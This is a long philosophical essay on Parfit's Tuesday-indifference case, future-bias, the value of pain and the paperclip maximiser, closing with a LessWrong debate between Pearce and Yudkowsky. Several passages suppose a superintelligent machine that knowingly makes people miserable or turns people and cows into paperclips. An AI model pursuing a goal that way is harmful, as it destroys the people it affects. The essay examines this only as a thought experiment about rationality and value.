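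To separate the two motives, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, either of which a machine will give him. The machine will make sure he fully experiences the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. Choosing Wednesday would show that Indy was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is as indifferent as Parfit intended, and Chappell still considers him just as irrational.

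Street could accept the second option and say that Indy, if he really chooses Tuesday, is strange but not irrational. Chappell's example doesn't refute this, but it does take away the comparison with the monk that made her view easy to accept. She would then have to say that our intuition is mistaken, perhaps because our own aversion to pain is so strong that we can't help condemning anyone who lacks it.

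### Disliking a pain and wanting to be without it

Parfit agreed with Hume that it isn't irrational to like or dislike a sensation. His examples were people who love or hate cold showers, and the many people who can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind similar squeaks. In his view, people are open to criticism only when they choose between possible pains or pleasures, as the man with the two operations does.

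He developed this idea in *On What Matters* (2011), where he used the name "meta-hedonic" for the want not to be having a sensation that one dislikes. In a late draft that Sobel quotes, he listed several ways in which such wants differ from the dislikes themselves. For a patient in the dentist's chair, the two attitudes compare as follows:

| | Disliking the feeling of the drill | Wanting not to have a feeling that she dislikes |
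|---|---|---|
| What the attitude is about | The sensation | Being in the state of having a sensation she dislikes |
| What would fulfil it | Nothing, since dislikes are not the kind of thing that anyone can fulfil | The sensation stops, or she stops disliking it |
| Whether it can concern tomorrow | No, she can dislike only what she is feeling now | Yes |
| Whether it makes her state bad | Yes | No |
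| Whether she has a reason for it | No | Yes, because her state is bad |

If Parfit is right, the argument about paperclips is correct about dislikes. Reason doesn't require anyone to dislike the feeling of a drill, and a creature that enjoyed it would not be making a mistake. But on his view, if the patient will dislike the feeling, she has a reason to want to avoid it. Premise 4 of that argument, that reason does not require anyone to want paperclips, would then have no true counterpart for the wish to avoid agony.

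When Hume's man says he "hates pain", he could mean that he dislikes the sensation or that he wants to avoid a sensation he will dislike. He may well have no reason for the dislike, but he can explain wanting to avoid the sensation by saying that it will be awful. Parfit also noticed that Hume ended his story by saying that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit thought Hume had forgotten his own theory and should have written "desired", because calling something desirable implies that there is a reason to want it.

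Sobel doubts that the distinction shows that dislikes are not desires. Disliking the drill differs from wanting to be rid of feelings that one dislikes, but both could still be kinds of desire. Some desires may, like dislikes, concern only what a person is feeling now. And it is hard to see how we could find out which of two sensations someone dislikes more except by asking which she would rather have for the way it feels.

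The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested that someone can want a sensation without liking it. For example, a person who has never felt serious pain might want a moment of it for the novelty. Sobel replies that this person wants something new and does not want the pain for how it feels. That seems right about most such people. If Sobel is also right that dislikes are desires, then Parfit's own account makes the badness of pain depend on a desire, as subjectivists believe it does.

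### The argument from agony

The Tuesday man's attitude is so odd that people may not trust their reactions to him. Parfit's later argument needs only the thought that everyone has a reason to avoid agony:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. If all reasons depended on what people now want, or would now want after ideal deliberation, some people could have no such reason.
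3. So not all reasons depend on what people now want or would want.

Parfit had three arguments against subjectivism, and Sobel points out that this is the only one he called "decisive". A more traditional objection is that people have reasons to be moral even if they don't care about morality. Many subjectivists deny this, but it is much harder to deny that someone who faces a month of agony has a reason to avoid it even if he doesn't mind.

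Premise 2 requires that someone could know he will be in agony next month, think about it as clearly as anyone could, and still not care. A subjectivist might object that nobody can be in agony without strongly wanting it to stop. Parfit agreed, but pointed out that the person will have this desire next month and may not have it today.

She might then say that the desire he will have next month gives him a reason today. Parfit considered this reply in the case of a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't start caring if she thought it over. If she later gets lung cancer, the illness will frustrate many of her strongest desires. But desire-based theories, as Parfit understood them, count only the desires a person has now or would have now after deliberation. Anyone who says that the smoker's future desires give her a reason to stop therefore agrees with Parfit that she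 ought to care about something she doesn't care about.

### Sobel's subjectivist answer

Sobel accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring that about. During the agony, the sufferer will have a reason to escape it because he will intensely dislike what he is feeling. Under the principle, he therefore has a reason now to help himself avoid the agony, whether or not he cares about it today.

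The principle also applies to the Tuesday man. He will mind the pain when Tuesday comes, so he has a reason on Monday to choose the Wednesday operation. If Sobel is right, a subjectivist can agree with Parfit that the man is ignoring a strong reason, so the Tuesday case doesn't refute subjectivism.

Parfit thought that subjectivists could not appeal to a principle like this, because it applies even to people who don't care about their future. Sobel replies that subjectivists have always accepted some rules that apply to people whatever they want, such as the rule that preferences should be transitive. The transfer principle also doesn't specify what is worth wanting, and it gives a person no guidance until she comes to care about one thing and not another. If Parfit still refused to call the view subjectivism, Sobel would give up the name, because every reason would still derive from attitudes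 that people have no reason to have.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a harder problem in an earlier book. If I must consider what my future self will care about, why don't I also have to consider what other people care about? Sobel answers that my future concerns, unlike other people's, are mine, because a person is a single being who lasts through time.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, rejects this answer although he is a subjectivist. He says that his birthday in ten years' time will be his birthday, but that doesn't mean he should celebrate it today. He also thinks Sobel argues in a circle, because Sobel justifies the principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, which assumes that future concerns should count today.

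Shemmer adds that the principle demands too much. Suppose a scholar knows that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only for money. He has nothing against such a life, but it doesn't attract him. The principle seems to require him to start working towards it now. Sobel admits that cases where a person's present and future values conflict need more discussion, and points out that a principle about agony alone would be enough to answer Parfit. But a subjectivist who adopted that narrower principle would have to explain why future agony gives us a reason to act now when a future love of money doesn't, and the natural explanation is that agony matters more, whatever we now want.

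Shemmer thinks a person's future reasons only sometimes count in the present, depending on how stable she has reason to keep her attitudes to the future. This handles the scholar's case well. But it seems to allow that someone could have no reason today to avoid agony next month, which both Parfit and Sobel find unbelievable.

The dispute matters for subjectivism, but Sobel's answer doesn't help anyone criticise the paperclip maximiser. If the machine will have a reason tomorrow to make paperclips, Sobel's principle gives it a reason today to order the wire. A subjectivist can therefore condemn both the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and the person who ignores his own future agony, without ranking freedom from pain above paperclips.

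### Ten hours of pain yesterday or one hour today

Most of us have a preference about the timing of pain that seems as hard to justify as the Tuesday man's. Parfit illustrates it with a case quoted in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips, 2021). He imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation without anaesthetic. Patients take a drug afterwards that makes them forget it. His nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit says he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours.

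Philosophers call this attitude future-bias. It also affects how we schedule pleasures and pains, because we like to have pains behind us and pleasures ahead of us. Parfit (1984) remembered deciding on his tenth birthday that from then on he would eat the marzipan last. Many philosophers think future-bias is obviously rational, and some think there would be something wrong with a patient who lacked it.

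But the patient prefers more pain in his life to less, purely because of when it happens. If timing alone can't justify the Tuesday man's choice, it is not clear how it can justify the patient's relief. Phillips points out that someone who was certain to be tortured this afternoon, and could do nothing about it, would still wish that the torture were already over. So the fact that we can't change the past doesn't seem to justify caring less about it.

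David Brink noticed that the bias is also rather selective. He might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past, though he would not make the same choice about pain. We also don't seem to have the bias about the pains of people who are far away. Brink suggested that we may just dread the anticipation of pain, which is itself unpleasant, or that evolution gave us the bias for reasons unrelated to whether it is rational.

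Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues that future-bias leads people to make irrational trade-offs between pleasure and other goods. His example is Victoria, who gives past pleasures and pains one-fifth of the weight she gives future ones. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 units to her, an hour of mowing costs her 10 units of discomfort, and an hour of sunbathing gives her 10 units of pleasure. Once the hour is over, the pleasure and the discomfort shrink, but the value of the lawn does not:

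| | Mowing the lawn | Sunbathing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hour | 15 − 10 = 5 | 10 |
| After the hour | 15 − 2 = 13 | 2 |

Victoria therefore chooses to sunbathe and then wishes she had mowed the lawn, although she has learned nothing new about either. In another of Dougherty's examples, she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. After five hours, she reflects that they now count for no more than one future hour, and wonders whether she has done her share.

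The riverbank example is a weaker objection to future-bias than it looks, because Victoria can discount her past pain when she feels relieved that it is over and still measure her contribution by how much the work hurt at the time. Her regret about the lawn is harder to explain away. Dougherty accepts that many people will remain more confident that future-bias is rational than they are of any premise in an argument against it, and he offers his examples as part of a cumulative case.

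Phillips thinks both sides are wrong, because future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. She argues that we can assess a preference only if the person could, in principle, reflect on both options and work out how much each matters to her. If someone ticks a box to say she would rather sit on a round square than stand on a round triangle, but can't imagine either, it makes no sense to ask whether her preference is rational. For pleasures and pains, Phillips says, a person must be able to represent the options "from the inside", including whatever feature her preference rests on. The pastness of a pain might be hard to represent this way, because imagining a pain from the inside means imagining how it feels while it lasts, and yesterday's pain felt no more past at the time than tomorrow's will.

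The day of the week doesn't show up in the feeling of a pain either, so we might worry that the Tuesday man is beyond criticism too. Phillips could answer that the Tuesday man's preference shows in his choices. She thinks we can understand the bias towards the near through people's choices, but nobody can choose to have had an operation yesterday.

Even if Phillips is wrong, future-bias makes it harder to say what is wrong with the Tuesday man's preference. He and the patient both prefer a greater pain to a lesser one because of its timing, but most people think the Tuesday man is mad and the patient is sensible. If they are right, the Tuesday man's preference can't be irrational just because it depends on timing, and the difference between past and future must matter in a way that the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday does not.

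### Whether the machine draws an arbitrary line

Parfit thought that the clearest cases of irrational concern involve someone who cares about a thing and then cares less about some instances of it because of a "purely positional" property, such as falling on a Tuesday or being more than a mile away. The paperclip maximiser does nothing like this. It wants paperclips on every day of the week and in every galaxy. We could design a machine that was indifferent to paperclips made on Tuesdays, and Parfit's test would count against that machine, but not against the original. (Bostrom, who also discusses the Tuesday man, needs only the point that such an agent could still be intelligent.)

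The machine ignores the people it turns into paperclips, but Parfit wrote in 1984 that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". He left open whether reason requires us to care about other people's needs, so although the Tuesday case doesn't show that the machine is irrational, he was not committed to saying that it is rational.

The machine wants paperclips for their own sake, so the line between paperclips and staples separates what it cares about from what it doesn't, rather than dividing the things it cares about. A critic might call the line arbitrary, since both are bits of bent wire that hold paper together. This would be a good objection if the machine cared about holding paper together.

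The Tuesday man can try the same defence. He can say that he has never cared about pain in general, only about pain on the other six days. To answer him, we have to say that Tuesday's pain is the same sort of thing as Wednesday's and matters for the same reason. It helps that he will mind Tuesday's pain just as much when it comes, but we are still making a claim about which similarities count. The same difficulty arose in Broome's discussion of Maurice's holiday, because people can escape almost any charge of inconsistency if they may draw distinctions wherever they like.

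One proposal is to judge which distinctions are arbitrary in the way scientists choose between theories. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists prefer the simpler one, so they would reject a theory on which gravity works differently on Tuesdays if a theory without the exception did just as well. Perhaps needless exceptions count against ends in the same way. Sobel reports a related argument by Smith that the Tuesday man's desires are less coherent and unified than those of someone who cares about pain on every day, so ideal deliberation would remove the exception.

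Parfit replied that we can't call a distinction arbitrary until we know which facts give people reasons. We call it arbitrary to prefer an operation because it is on a Tuesday, but we don't call it arbitrary to prefer one because it is less painful. He thought this was because being less painful is a reason to prefer an operation and being on a Tuesday isn't. Sobel thinks this begs the question against subjectivists, who can explain the difference by what the man will mind later. On either view, the complexity of the man's preferences isn't enough to make him irrational.

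Judging ends by their simplicity also gives the wrong results in other cases. A mother who cares more about her own daughter than about other children has more complicated concerns than someone who cares about all children equally, but few people would call her irrational. The paperclip maximiser has about the simplest end imaginable. If needless complexity made ends less rational, the machine would be more rational than any person who cares about music, friendship, justice and good food, and that person would become more rational by giving up all but one of these.

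A defender could say that simplicity only breaks ties, as it does in science, and that human ends are complicated because many different things are worth wanting. But scientific theories try to describe how things are, and simplicity breaks ties between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Two ends could be tied in that sense only if there were something that ends were supposed to get right. If some things are worth wanting and others aren't, needless exceptions in someone's ends may be a sign that they are mistaken about what is worth wanting. But there is no reason to expect simpler ends to be better if nothing is worth wanting.

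Parfit also had a more direct criticism, since he held that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But he was reluctant to apply it. Nagel had imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit called this "an excellent whim", though he thought parsley in the sea was a poor one. If wanting parsley on the moon is not irrational, wanting a paperclip there might not be either. To criticise a machine that wants only paperclips, an objectivist needs to show that they are not worth wanting in such numbers, given what would be lost in making them. The example of the Tuesday man doesn't establish this, because his mistake is about something he already cares about.

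## Whether the feel of pleasure and pain gives a reason that paperclips lack

Parfit's example takes it for granted that pain is worth avoiding on the other six days of the week. An objectivist who wants to criticise the paperclip maximiser has to say how we know this, and why we don't know the same about a shortage of paperclips. Many objectivists answer that anyone who has been in agony knows what is wrong with it. Set out in steps, their argument is:

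1. Whoever feels agony is directly aware that it is bad.
2. Its badness gives everyone a reason to avoid or prevent it.
3. No experience shows that paperclips are good.
4. So it is a mistake to prefer paperclips to relief from agony.

Philosophers call the direct awareness in premise 1 "acquaintance". A patient with a toothache is directly aware of the pain, while the dentist has to infer it from an X-ray and a wince.

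People who accept this argument can agree with Hume that thought alone would never have taught us to avoid agony, because they think we learn it by feeling. If they are right, the original argument about paperclips is wrong to limit what reason requires to truths of logic and what is knowable a priori. Reason would sometimes require us to want what experience has shown to be worth wanting, much as it requires us to believe what the evidence supports.

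### Nagel, Goldstein, Rawlette and Sinhababu

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, imagined someone asking how the pain of a man groaning in the next hospital bed could give anyone else a reason to want him to have a painkiller. Nagel called the question crazy, because the man's pain is "just as awful as yours". He explained this further in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), arguing that when we consider a pain without regard to whose it is, we rightly take on the sufferer's attitude and judge that "this experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it". He thought we lose nothing by leaving out whose pain it is, because the sufferer's most basic sense that the pain is bad does not include the thought that it is hers. His version therefore tries to support premise 2 as well as premise 1.

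Irwin Goldstein used the feel of pain to answer Hume's question about the man who exercises. In *Why People Prefer Pleasure to Pain* (1980), he argued that we avoid pain because it gives us a reason to avoid it and intelligent creatures tend to respond to reasons. Hume had thought our aversion to pain was just a fact about how animals are made. If so, another species could presumably feel exactly what we feel in agony and love it. Goldstein can explain why that is so hard to imagine, but so can a subjectivist, who can say that we wouldn't call a feeling agony if the creature loved it.

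In a later paper, Goldstein wrote that every pleasure is good, because pleasurableness is what makes pleasure good and every pleasure has it. He asked, "How could pleasure fail to be intrinsically good?" *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* (LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield, 2023) quotes this paper and disagrees with it.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who studied under both Nagel and Street, thinks pleasure must be good and pain bad because of what "good" and "bad" mean. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* describes an imaginary scientist who lists every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that these words both describe and evaluate the experiences. On her view, if nobody had ever felt pleasure or pain, people might still have sought some things and avoided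 others, but they would not have known what it was for anything to justify doing so.

This conflicts with a famous argument of Moore's. He held that we can sensibly ask whether things with any given descriptive property are good, so "good" can't just mean having that property. Allan Gibbard has argued similarly that if "pleasant" and "good" meant the same, it would be incoherent to say that not everything pleasant is good. Rawlette answers that "pleasant" means the same as "intrinsically good", not "good" in general. Someone who says that not everything pleasant is good may mean that some pleasures have bad effects, which is true. But she thinks it would be incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

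But her definition also rules out a less extreme denial, that pleasant feelings are intrinsically neither good nor bad. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield hold this view, and they don't seem to have misunderstood the word "pleasure". Her definition also makes premise 1 easier to defend and premise 2 harder to defend. If "intrinsically bad" just means "feels bad", nobody in agony could doubt that their agony is intrinsically bad, but a critic can still ask why the fact that something feels bad counts against it.

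In *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that people disagree about morality so widely that the processes behind most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. He thinks introspection is more reliable, at least about what our experiences are like, and that it lets us notice the goodness of pleasure just as we notice the brightness of lemon yellow. If no other source of moral belief is reliable, then pleasure and its opposite are the only things we know to be good or bad. This adds an argument for premise 3, because it gives a reason to distrust anyone, human or machine, who says that paperclips are obviously good.

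A more cautious objectivist could weaken premise 1. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, claims only that a severely painful experience gives its subject evidence that the experience is bad in some way. Evidence can mislead, so Rachels does not have to say that people in pain are infallible about the pain's value. But even this claim about evidence is too strong if the apparent badness comes from the sufferer's attitude to the pain and not from the pain itself.

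### Pain that people do not mind

In 1928 two Viennese doctors, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, described a condition they called pain asymbolia. Patients with it say that a pinprick hurts but seem not to mind. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues reported on six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. The patients could tell sharp from dull and recognised painful stimuli as painful, but they hardly pulled away, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. They also failed to react normally to threats.

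If these patients feel what we feel and see nothing bad in it, then feeling a pain is not enough to make a person aware that it is bad. Rawlette denies that they feel what we feel. She divides ordinary pain into the bodily sensation, such as a sharp or dull feeling in the hand, and a further feeling of badness. Morphine, some brain lesions and lobotomy, which is now discredited, can remove the feeling of badness and leave the sensation. On this view, the asymbolic patient lacks the part of pain that premise 1 is about, much as someone with a blocked nose misses most of the flavour of a curry.

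A subjectivist can accept that something is missing and say it is the patient's aversion, not a feeling. Rawlette gives several reasons to think it is a feeling. People sometimes pull away by reflex without any conscious pain, so the badness of pain can't consist in avoidance behaviour. Newborn babies feel pain before they can make plans, so its badness can't consist in a plan to avoid the sensation. It can't be a state of bodily arousal either, because an injection of adrenaline can go with cheerfulness or irritation, depending on the situation.

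These points count against the views they mention, but not against the most plausible rival, which is that the patient no longer wants the sensation to stop. A baby can want something to stop without having a plan, and a reflex is not a want. The three points therefore don't refute Heathwood's account of pleasure and pain, on which a sensation is a pain because the person who has it is averse to it. Christine Korsgaard holds a similar view. In a passage that Rawlette quotes, she asks why lying down helps if the painfulness lies in the sensations, which do not change, and concludes that "pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it". Rawlette can reply that relaxing changes how bad the experience feels, and both explanations fit what happens when people lie down.

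The philosopher Colin Klein suggests instead that patients with asymbolia feel ordinary pain but have stopped caring about their bodies, which would also explain why threats don't alarm them. If he is right, the cases are harder for Rawlette to handle, because the patients would feel the pain fully and still find nothing wrong with it.

But the patients whom Schilder, Stengel and Berthier described were reacting to pinpricks and the like, and they did not report being in agony. Premise 1 is about agony, and we don't normally use that word for a sensation that makes someone laugh. Asymbolia therefore doesn't refute premise 1, but it does suggest that much of what is bad about pain is something beyond the sensation. If this is a feeling, as Rawlette says, objectivists can still say that agony is bad because of how it feels. If it is the sufferer's desperate wish for the sensation to end, then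 agony is bad because of what the sufferer wants, as subjectivists already hold.

### Philosophers who deny that pain is bad in itself

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield accept that pain hurts and can be bad, but they think it is never bad in itself. On their view, pain is bad when it keeps us from doing what is good or right, and good when it helps us avoid something bad or draws our attention to an injury. Pleasure is bad when it leads us to do wrong.

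LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield note that philosophers seldom argue for the view that pain is bad in itself. John Stuart Mill wrote that nobody can directly prove an ultimate end to be good, and the political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld, who calls suffering evil in itself, says he has no argument for this. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield explain philosophers' confidence in the view by comparing it with Hume's theory of causation. Hume thought that when we often see two kinds of event together, we come to believe that one must produce the other. They think something similar happens with pain. Philosophers usually discuss it in cases of cruelty or injury, where something else is already wrong, and end up attributing the badness to the pain.

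This may be true of some examples, but it is hard to apply to a migraine. Nobody has wronged the person who has one, and her head is often not injured. She doesn't need to have read about cruelty to think the migraine is bad.

Their main argument relies on cases where pain seems good or appropriate. Remorse is painful, for example, but we would think less of a murderer who felt none. They borrow a test from Korsgaard, who says that if something is good only in some circumstances, its goodness must come from those circumstances. They conclude that if the murderer's pain is good and a migraine is bad, pain can't be bad in itself.

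Rawlette could reply as she does about a torturer's pleasure. She accepts that this pleasure is just as good in itself as the equal pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird, but says that a disposition to enjoy torture is so dangerous to everyone else that its badness far outweighs the goodness of the pleasure. By the same reasoning, remorse is bad in itself, but we are better off with people who feel it. Many people will find her view of torture hard to accept, because they think the torturer's enjoyment makes the scene worse even if he dies the next day and never harms anyone again.

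The opposite view has trouble explaining why useless pain is bad. If pain is bad only when it gets in the way of something worthwhile, it isn't clear what is wrong with agony in the last hour of a man's life, when he has nothing left to do. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield could say that it keeps him from saying goodbye to his family, but he may have no family. A more natural answer is that some pains, perhaps including remorse, are part of a larger whole that is good, but this man's pain is not.

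### What natural selection would have made us believe

Animals that minded being burned left more descendants than animals that did not. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argued that this sort of history is a problem for anyone who thinks some things are good or bad independently of our attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. If it did not tend to lead us towards the independent truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had ended up near it. If it did, spotting what is truly good must have helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks the second suggestion is bad science. Minding burns helped our ancestors because burns injure the body, and adding that burns are also bad explains nothing more.

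Defenders of premise 1 can say that pain is a special case. We might believe in loyalty to our own tribe only because loyal tribes survived, but a person in agony is not relying on an inherited belief, because she is judging part of her own experience. Street considered this reply, and defined pain as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes to count in favour of whatever would stop it. On that definition, the badness of pain depends on the creature's evaluative attitude, as she thinks all value does. An objectivist could instead define pain as the bare sensation, without the attitude. But then the dilemma returns, because we would need to know why natural selection made us averse to the same sensation that merits aversion.

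Using Rawlette's distinction, an objectivist can say that pain includes a feeling that is bad whatever the creature thinks about it, and that natural selection led animals to have this feeling when injured. But the objectivist then has to explain why selection would favour a feeling that is really bad over one that merely makes animals pull away.

The philosopher Guy Kahane discussed the same problem in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer had argued that evolution explains away our preference for ourselves and our families, but not the principle that we should promote everyone's good equally, since that principle would hardly have helped our ancestors reproduce. Kahane pointed out that we can't apply the principle until we know what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad for them is about as clear an example as we could find of a belief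 that natural selection would have given us whether or not it was true. If evolution discredits partiality, it seems to discredit that belief as well.

Kahane's point makes it harder to use evolution selectively, though it does not show that pain isn't bad. Someone who dismissed parental love as merely a product of evolution, but trusted her own horror of pain, would have to show that acquaintance protects her belief about pain and not the beliefs that come from parental love. Sinhababu needs this protection more than Nagel does, because he distrusts nearly every other source of moral belief.

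William James raised a question in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that may help the objectivist. He was arguing against the theory that feelings are by-products of the brain and have no effect on what we do. If that theory were true, he asked, why shouldn't burning give us "thrills of delight", and breathing cause agony? Natural selection can explain why harmful things generally hurt, but only if hurting affects behaviour. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, and acted on its enjoyment, would die within minutes. If the enjoyment had no effect, the animal would come up for air like any other, so selection would not favour animals that found suffocation painful.

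Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy, learned from his work how much people rely on the feeling of pain to avoid injury. Leprosy destroys feeling in the hands and feet, so patients injure themselves without noticing. As Rawlette recounts, Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were risking a finger or toe. The patients understood the warnings but carried on anyway. Brand's team then built a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it. The pain got the patients' attention, but they switched the system off.

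Rawlette takes this as evidence that the brain has to represent danger with something that is itself bad. Brand's results do suggest that a warning light is no substitute for pain. But a subjectivist can explain them equally well. The patients were strongly averse to the pain but not to the light, so only the pain changed what they did.

James's question has the same limitation. It is a good objection to the theory that feelings have no effects, but both Goldstein and Street can answer it. Goldstein can say that pain drives animals away from harm because pain is bad and they respond to its badness. Street can say that natural selection made animals averse to the sensations that injuries cause, and that this aversion makes the sensations hurt. To choose between these answers, we need to know whether the badness explains the aversion or the reverse. We would expect harm and pain to match either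 way.

### From the sufferer's reason to everyone's

According to premise 2, everyone has a reason to prevent agony, which goes beyond the claim that agony is bad for the person who feels it. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone, and agent-relative if it depends on who the agent is. The groaning man's reason to ask for a painkiller could be of either kind. If his reason is that his pain ought to stop, the patient in the next bed also has a reason to call the nurse, but if it is that the pain is his, she may have no reason to do anything.

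Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel has not shown whether pain is bad for everybody or only for the person who feels it. The two patients' pains could be equally awful, as Nagel says, even if each is bad only for the patient who feels it. Similarly, if two chess players care equally about winning, it doesn't follow that either has a reason to help the other win.

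Nagel tried to fill this gap with his remark about what it is like to be in pain. If the thought that the pain is mine plays no part in my sense that it is bad, then perhaps its badness has nothing to do with its being mine. But this doesn't follow either. A thirsty horse probably has no concept of itself, so its urge to drink can't include the thought that the thirst is its own. Yet we wouldn't conclude that the horse has an urge to find water for all other horses.

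Rawlette offers three arguments of her own. The first is that when she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help ought to. Many people would agree, but others might say that they feel only a wish for the pain to stop, and that the thought about other people comes later. Her second argument is that the feeling of badness doesn't refer to any action or agent. We learn what to do about it only by learning what causes and prevents it, and other people's actions can prevent my pain as well as mine can. A critic could answer that if the feeling refers to nobody, we can't tell from it who has a reason to act, and may not be able to tell that anyone does.

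Her third argument is the most interesting because it starts from a claim that most egoists accept, that I have a reason today to avoid pain next year. Rawlette follows the philosophers who think that being the same person over time is just a matter of continuity among experiences, beliefs and desires, with no further self that acts now and suffers later. She doesn't see why such continuity should affect how much a future pain matters. If next year's pain gives me a reason to avoid it although nothing deeper connects me to it, then your pain should give me a reason too.

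An egoist could respond to Rawlette's third argument by deciding that she has less reason than she thought to care about next year. That conclusion is uncomfortable because it would excuse people who ignore their own future agony. The argument therefore challenges anyone who accepts reasons of prudence but not reasons to help strangers, though it has no force against an agent who accepts neither.

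Korsgaard thinks the choice between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons is a false one. In her view, values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and depend on the structure of personal relations. This would explain why it seems crazy for a patient to ignore the man in the next bed, since the two can talk and ask each other for help. But if the reason comes from relations of this kind, an agent who had no such relations might not share it.

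How strong premise 2 must be depends on whether the machine can suffer. If it can, even an agent-relative version gives it a reason to end its own agony, though not ours. But people usually describe the paperclip maximiser as feeling nothing, so premise 2 must apply to an agent that has never felt pain and cannot.

### What else experience fails to show

Premise 3 seems easy to accept, because nobody has had an experience in which the goodness of paperclips was as plain as the badness of toothache. But experience doesn't seem to show the goodness of knowledge or loyalty that plainly either, only the goodness of the pleasure they bring. Suppose a historian wants to find out who drafted an obscure treaty, and expects the answer to please nobody, including herself. If acquaintance with pleasure and pain is our only evidence of value, she has no more evidence that her project is worthwhile than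 the machine has that paperclips are good.

Sinhababu and Rawlette accept this consequence, since they think only pleasure is good in itself. Rawlette also tries to make it less surprising. She thinks people are right to be wary of Nozick's experience machine, but for hedonistic reasons. Someone plugged into the machine would learn nothing about dangers to her future happiness and could do nothing about them if the machine broke down. Rawlette thinks plugging in would look a lot less crazy if we were certain that the machine would never break down and that our help was no longer any use to anyone.

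Nagel does not have to go that far, since he never says that acquaintance is the only way to find out what matters. But then he has to explain how else we find out. Someone who defends human ends by acquaintance alone can show at most that some of our appetites are better founded than the machine's, and must leave the historian in the same position as the machine.

### Pearce and his critics

In 2013 David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering, argued about this with someone who disagreed with him on nearly all of it. They were writing on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded, in the comments on a *Decision Theory FAQ* by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who used the name crazy88. One of the FAQ's examples was a woman called Jane choosing a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was not rational, because she ignored a cow's much stronger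 preference not to be harmed. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his side of the discussion.

A commenter called Larks answered that on LessWrong "rationality" meant getting what you want and believing what is true, and that neither determines what anyone should want. Another commenter, pragmatist, objected that if it is true that harming cows is bad, then a person who cares about believing truths should believe it. Larks agreed, but pointed out that Pearce still had to show that there were any such truths.

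Yudkowsky brought in the paperclip maximiser. He said he believed moral claims could be true, and that he knew it was better to be moral than to make paperclips. But he thought it was possible to build a powerful agent that was not moved by such truths. It could know perfectly well that it was making people miserable without this affecting what it did.

Pearce replied by describing a human paperclip fanatic. Electrodes in the right parts of his brain, or enough conditioning, could make a man value paperclips above everything. If we then cut the connections to his pleasure and pain centres, paperclips would lose their appeal, and he would realise that their value had come from his own feelings. Pearce thought agony was different because its badness doesn't come from anything else. He wrote that states of pleasure and pain have "a normative aspect built into their very nature".

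Sarokrae, another commenter, objected that this was not the agent Yudkowsky had in mind. Pearce's fanatic wants paperclips because they feel wonderful, so we can cure him by changing how he feels. Yudkowsky then explained that his own agent has an accurate model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It can do this without feeling pleasure or pain, or thinking that paperclips are valuable.

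Pearce accepted that a machine without feelings might do this. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that "narrow" superintelligences might turn people and cows into paperclips without any insight into what they were doing. But he denied that such a machine could understand agony and carry on. In a remark preserved on HedWeb, he said that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". He thought that finding out what agony is like would be a momentous discovery about the world, and that an agent that hadn't made it would be ignorant of a basic feature of nature and so not fully rational.

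The commenter shminux objected that understanding is not the same as empathy, since psychopaths can understand very well what their victims feel. Pearce conceded that a psychopath may predict other people's behaviour better than those people can, and may know that they are suffering. But he thought the psychopath was under the illusion of being the centre of the universe. In Pearce's view, someone who could represent another person's pain as if it were her own could not wantonly inflict it, because it would be like hurting herself.

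Yudkowsky objected that the machine could know everything about how people work, including why happiness seems so compelling to them and why they write papers about it, without being happy or wanting to be. If we count its lack of the experience as a lack of knowledge, he argued, we must also say that Pearce did not know what it was like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, since if he did, he would feel compelled to make paperclips. Pearce answered that he had seen no evidence that any such feeling about paperclips was possible, and asked how anything could matter without pleasure or pain.

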